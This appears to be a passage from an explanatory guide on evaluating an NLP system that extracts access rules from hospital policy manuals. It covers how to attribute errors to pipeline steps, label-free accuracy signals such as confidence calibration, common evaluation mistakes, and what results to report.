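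One repair alone gains five points and the other gains one, but together they gain nine. Some sentences have both a conversion error and a wrong boundary, so the system handles them correctly only when both are fixed. Gains can also overlap, because a sentence that either repair alone would fix counts towards both separate gains but only once towards the joint gain.

The share of the loss attributed to each step depends on the order of the repairs. Fixing sentence boundaries gains one point if done first and four if done after fixing the page text. A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages each repair's gain over all possible orders, which here gives 2.5 points to sentence boundaries and 6.5 to page text. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) uses it for a system that allocates investments, after testing all eight combinations of three repairs.

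Nushi, Kamar and colleagues tried this kind of diagnosis on a photo-captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). One component listed words for what was in the picture, another built sentences from them, and a third chose the best sentence. Paid workers corrected each component's output on 1,000 images, and other workers rated the final captions to determine whether they were satisfactory.

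| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Word list | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Sentences | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain. The choice of caption mattered most, although the designers had expected the word list to. Correcting only the words for activities didn't help (57.1%), partly because the next component couldn't make sensible sentences from them and wrote captions like "A woman holding an office".

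If correcting an error doesn't improve a system's output, *Verify Claims, Not Scores* treats the result as unresolved, because a later step may have ignored the improved input. *An Agentic Framework Using Rules and LLMs* (2026) may contain an example. In a system that extracts plant traits from documents, a different page-conversion tool slightly improved the recognition of species names but didn't increase the number of traits found.

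A large gain doesn't guarantee that a practical repair will work either. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service system with four steps, each run by a language model. Failures fell most when the step that selects a tool was given perfect output. But when they added examples of corrected mistakes to that step's instructions, failures became more serious with two of the three models tested and hardly changed with the third. They suggest that the later steps had adapted to the usual errors, though their evidence for this is preliminary. The hospital should rerun the whole test after any repair, even one to the step with the largest measured gain.

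### Signals that need no labels

Annotating 20 manuals takes expert time. The simplest signals for estimating accuracy without annotation are sentence length and the share of words that don't occur in the benchmark or training data. In Plank's test of three Dutch parsers, sentence length was almost useless for predicting accuracy. The share of unknown words correlated modestly with accuracy for two parsers (−0.39 and −0.28) but not for the third, which had a large dictionary and rules for guessing unfamiliar words.

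Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, did better only after Plank excluded the three cycling articles with long lists of winners. For MaltParser, the correlation was −0.57 without those articles and 0.04 with them. Policy manuals contain many lists, so perplexity could fail on them in the same way.

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish benchmark sentences from the hospital's own. If it is right about half the time on new sentences, it has found no difference. Near-perfect accuracy shows that the texts differ, but perhaps only in the names of wards, which may not affect the NLP system's performance. The words the classifier relies on are therefore more informative than its score.

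A visible difference between real and generated questions doesn't necessarily make the task harder. Kucia and Gawlik found that class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the generated ones, the largest gap for any topic. Yet among the seven largest topics that both sets covered, schedules were the only one where search did better on the students' questions, because their broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page.

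A system's average confidence score is an estimate of its accuracy if the system is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right on 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence. But calibration often fails on new kinds of text, which is where the evaluator needs it. In *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), models that estimated the prices of household appliances had much less reliable confidence scores on electronics, although scores from a separately trained part of the model stayed more reliable.

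*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness in programs trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly. They learn which questions tend to be easy, and what they learn doesn't transfer to different questions. When the questions changed, the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote was considerably more reliable, and it requires no training.

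More dependable confidence scores may still not be accurate enough. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested confidence on mathematics questions in languages other than those used for calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 for word probabilities and 0.08 for the paper's method. An error of 14 points could hide the whole 11-point difference in the hospital's test. Over- and underconfidence may partly cancel in an overall average, but the evaluator can't tell whether they do without labels.

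Confidence scores may also fail to flag the errors that matter most in a policy. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most methods of estimating confidence were well calibrated, but their scores changed little when an answer's meaning changed. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) adds a second signal, how widely a model's predictions are spread over the possible answers. Checking this spread could reveal that a system labels almost every rule a permission, but not that it occasionally drops a "not".

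For page conversion, *DocOCR-Eval* (2026) has a model look for garbled characters, bad word breaks and phrases that don't fit their context, then reread the image where something looks wrong. This method should catch nonsense words more easily than a missed strikethrough, which leaves readable text.

If the hospital had little time, it would learn more from labelling 100 randomly chosen sentences than from any of these signals. If the system got 74 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be roughly 65 to 83%, or wider if many sentences came from the same manuals. The signals are better for deciding which outputs a person should check. The back-translation check in NGAC-IR, for example, flagged 10.5% of sentences, and about a third of those contained errors, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest. But the share flagged was a poor estimate of the error rate, which was 4.3%.

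### Common mistakes

Discarding unreadable files is probably the easiest mistake to make, because it looks like routine cleanup. If the hospital drops the scan, raw accuracy rises from 74% to 77.9% and the gap shrinks from 11 points to 7.4, even though the system will still have to process scans once it is in use.

Annotators can also repair the text without meaning to. Someone who copies a sentence into a spreadsheet may fix a typo or join a broken line, and a "raw" run that uses the spreadsheet would then test the system on corrected text. Annotations should go in a separate file that refers to positions in the frozen document.

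Adjusting the system's instructions until it does well on the test manuals makes the score too high. *Best Practice* calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes and recommends separate sets of items for exploring, tuning and final testing. The hospital should keep all sentences from the same manual in one set, because some may be nearly identical. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70 to 80% of items for tuning, but an organisation that mainly wants a precise estimate should keep more for the final test.

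Finally, a scoring rule can count a difference in style as an error, as exact match did with "appointment_details". It can also distort the comparison between the two runs if cleaning the text happens to bring its wording closer to the answer key's. Judging faithfulness avoids this, but people need to check a representative sample of the decisions if a language model does the judging.

### What to report

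The hospital's results belong next to the score that the system's supplier published, here assumed to be 93%:

| Measure | Supplier's benchmark | Manuals, prepared text | Manuals, raw files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences right | 93% | 85% | 74% |
| Sentences right, leaving out the scan | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Sentences with no output | Not published | 0 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| False alarms in other sentences | Not published | Not tested | 30 of 600 |

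Even on cleaned manuals, the system scores eight points below its benchmark result. If the scoring rules are the same, most of that loss probably comes from differences between the benchmark's documents and the hospital's, or from sentences the benchmark left out. The system loses another 11 points when it is given the raw files instead.

The report should give the 11-point difference with a confidence interval computed by resampling whole documents, the four counts behind the difference, and the number of manuals and sentences tested. Readers also need to know how well the annotators agreed, how many sentences each kind of edit changed, and which version of the system was tested.

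The test should report precision and recall separately, because F1 can barely change when one rises and the other falls. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, letting the system also read page images raised recall from 0.37 to 0.43 but lowered precision from 0.46 to 0.38, so F1 stayed at about 0.4. For access rules, the hospital should also count the errors that would grant access that a manual forbids, since one of these could do more harm than several missed permissions.
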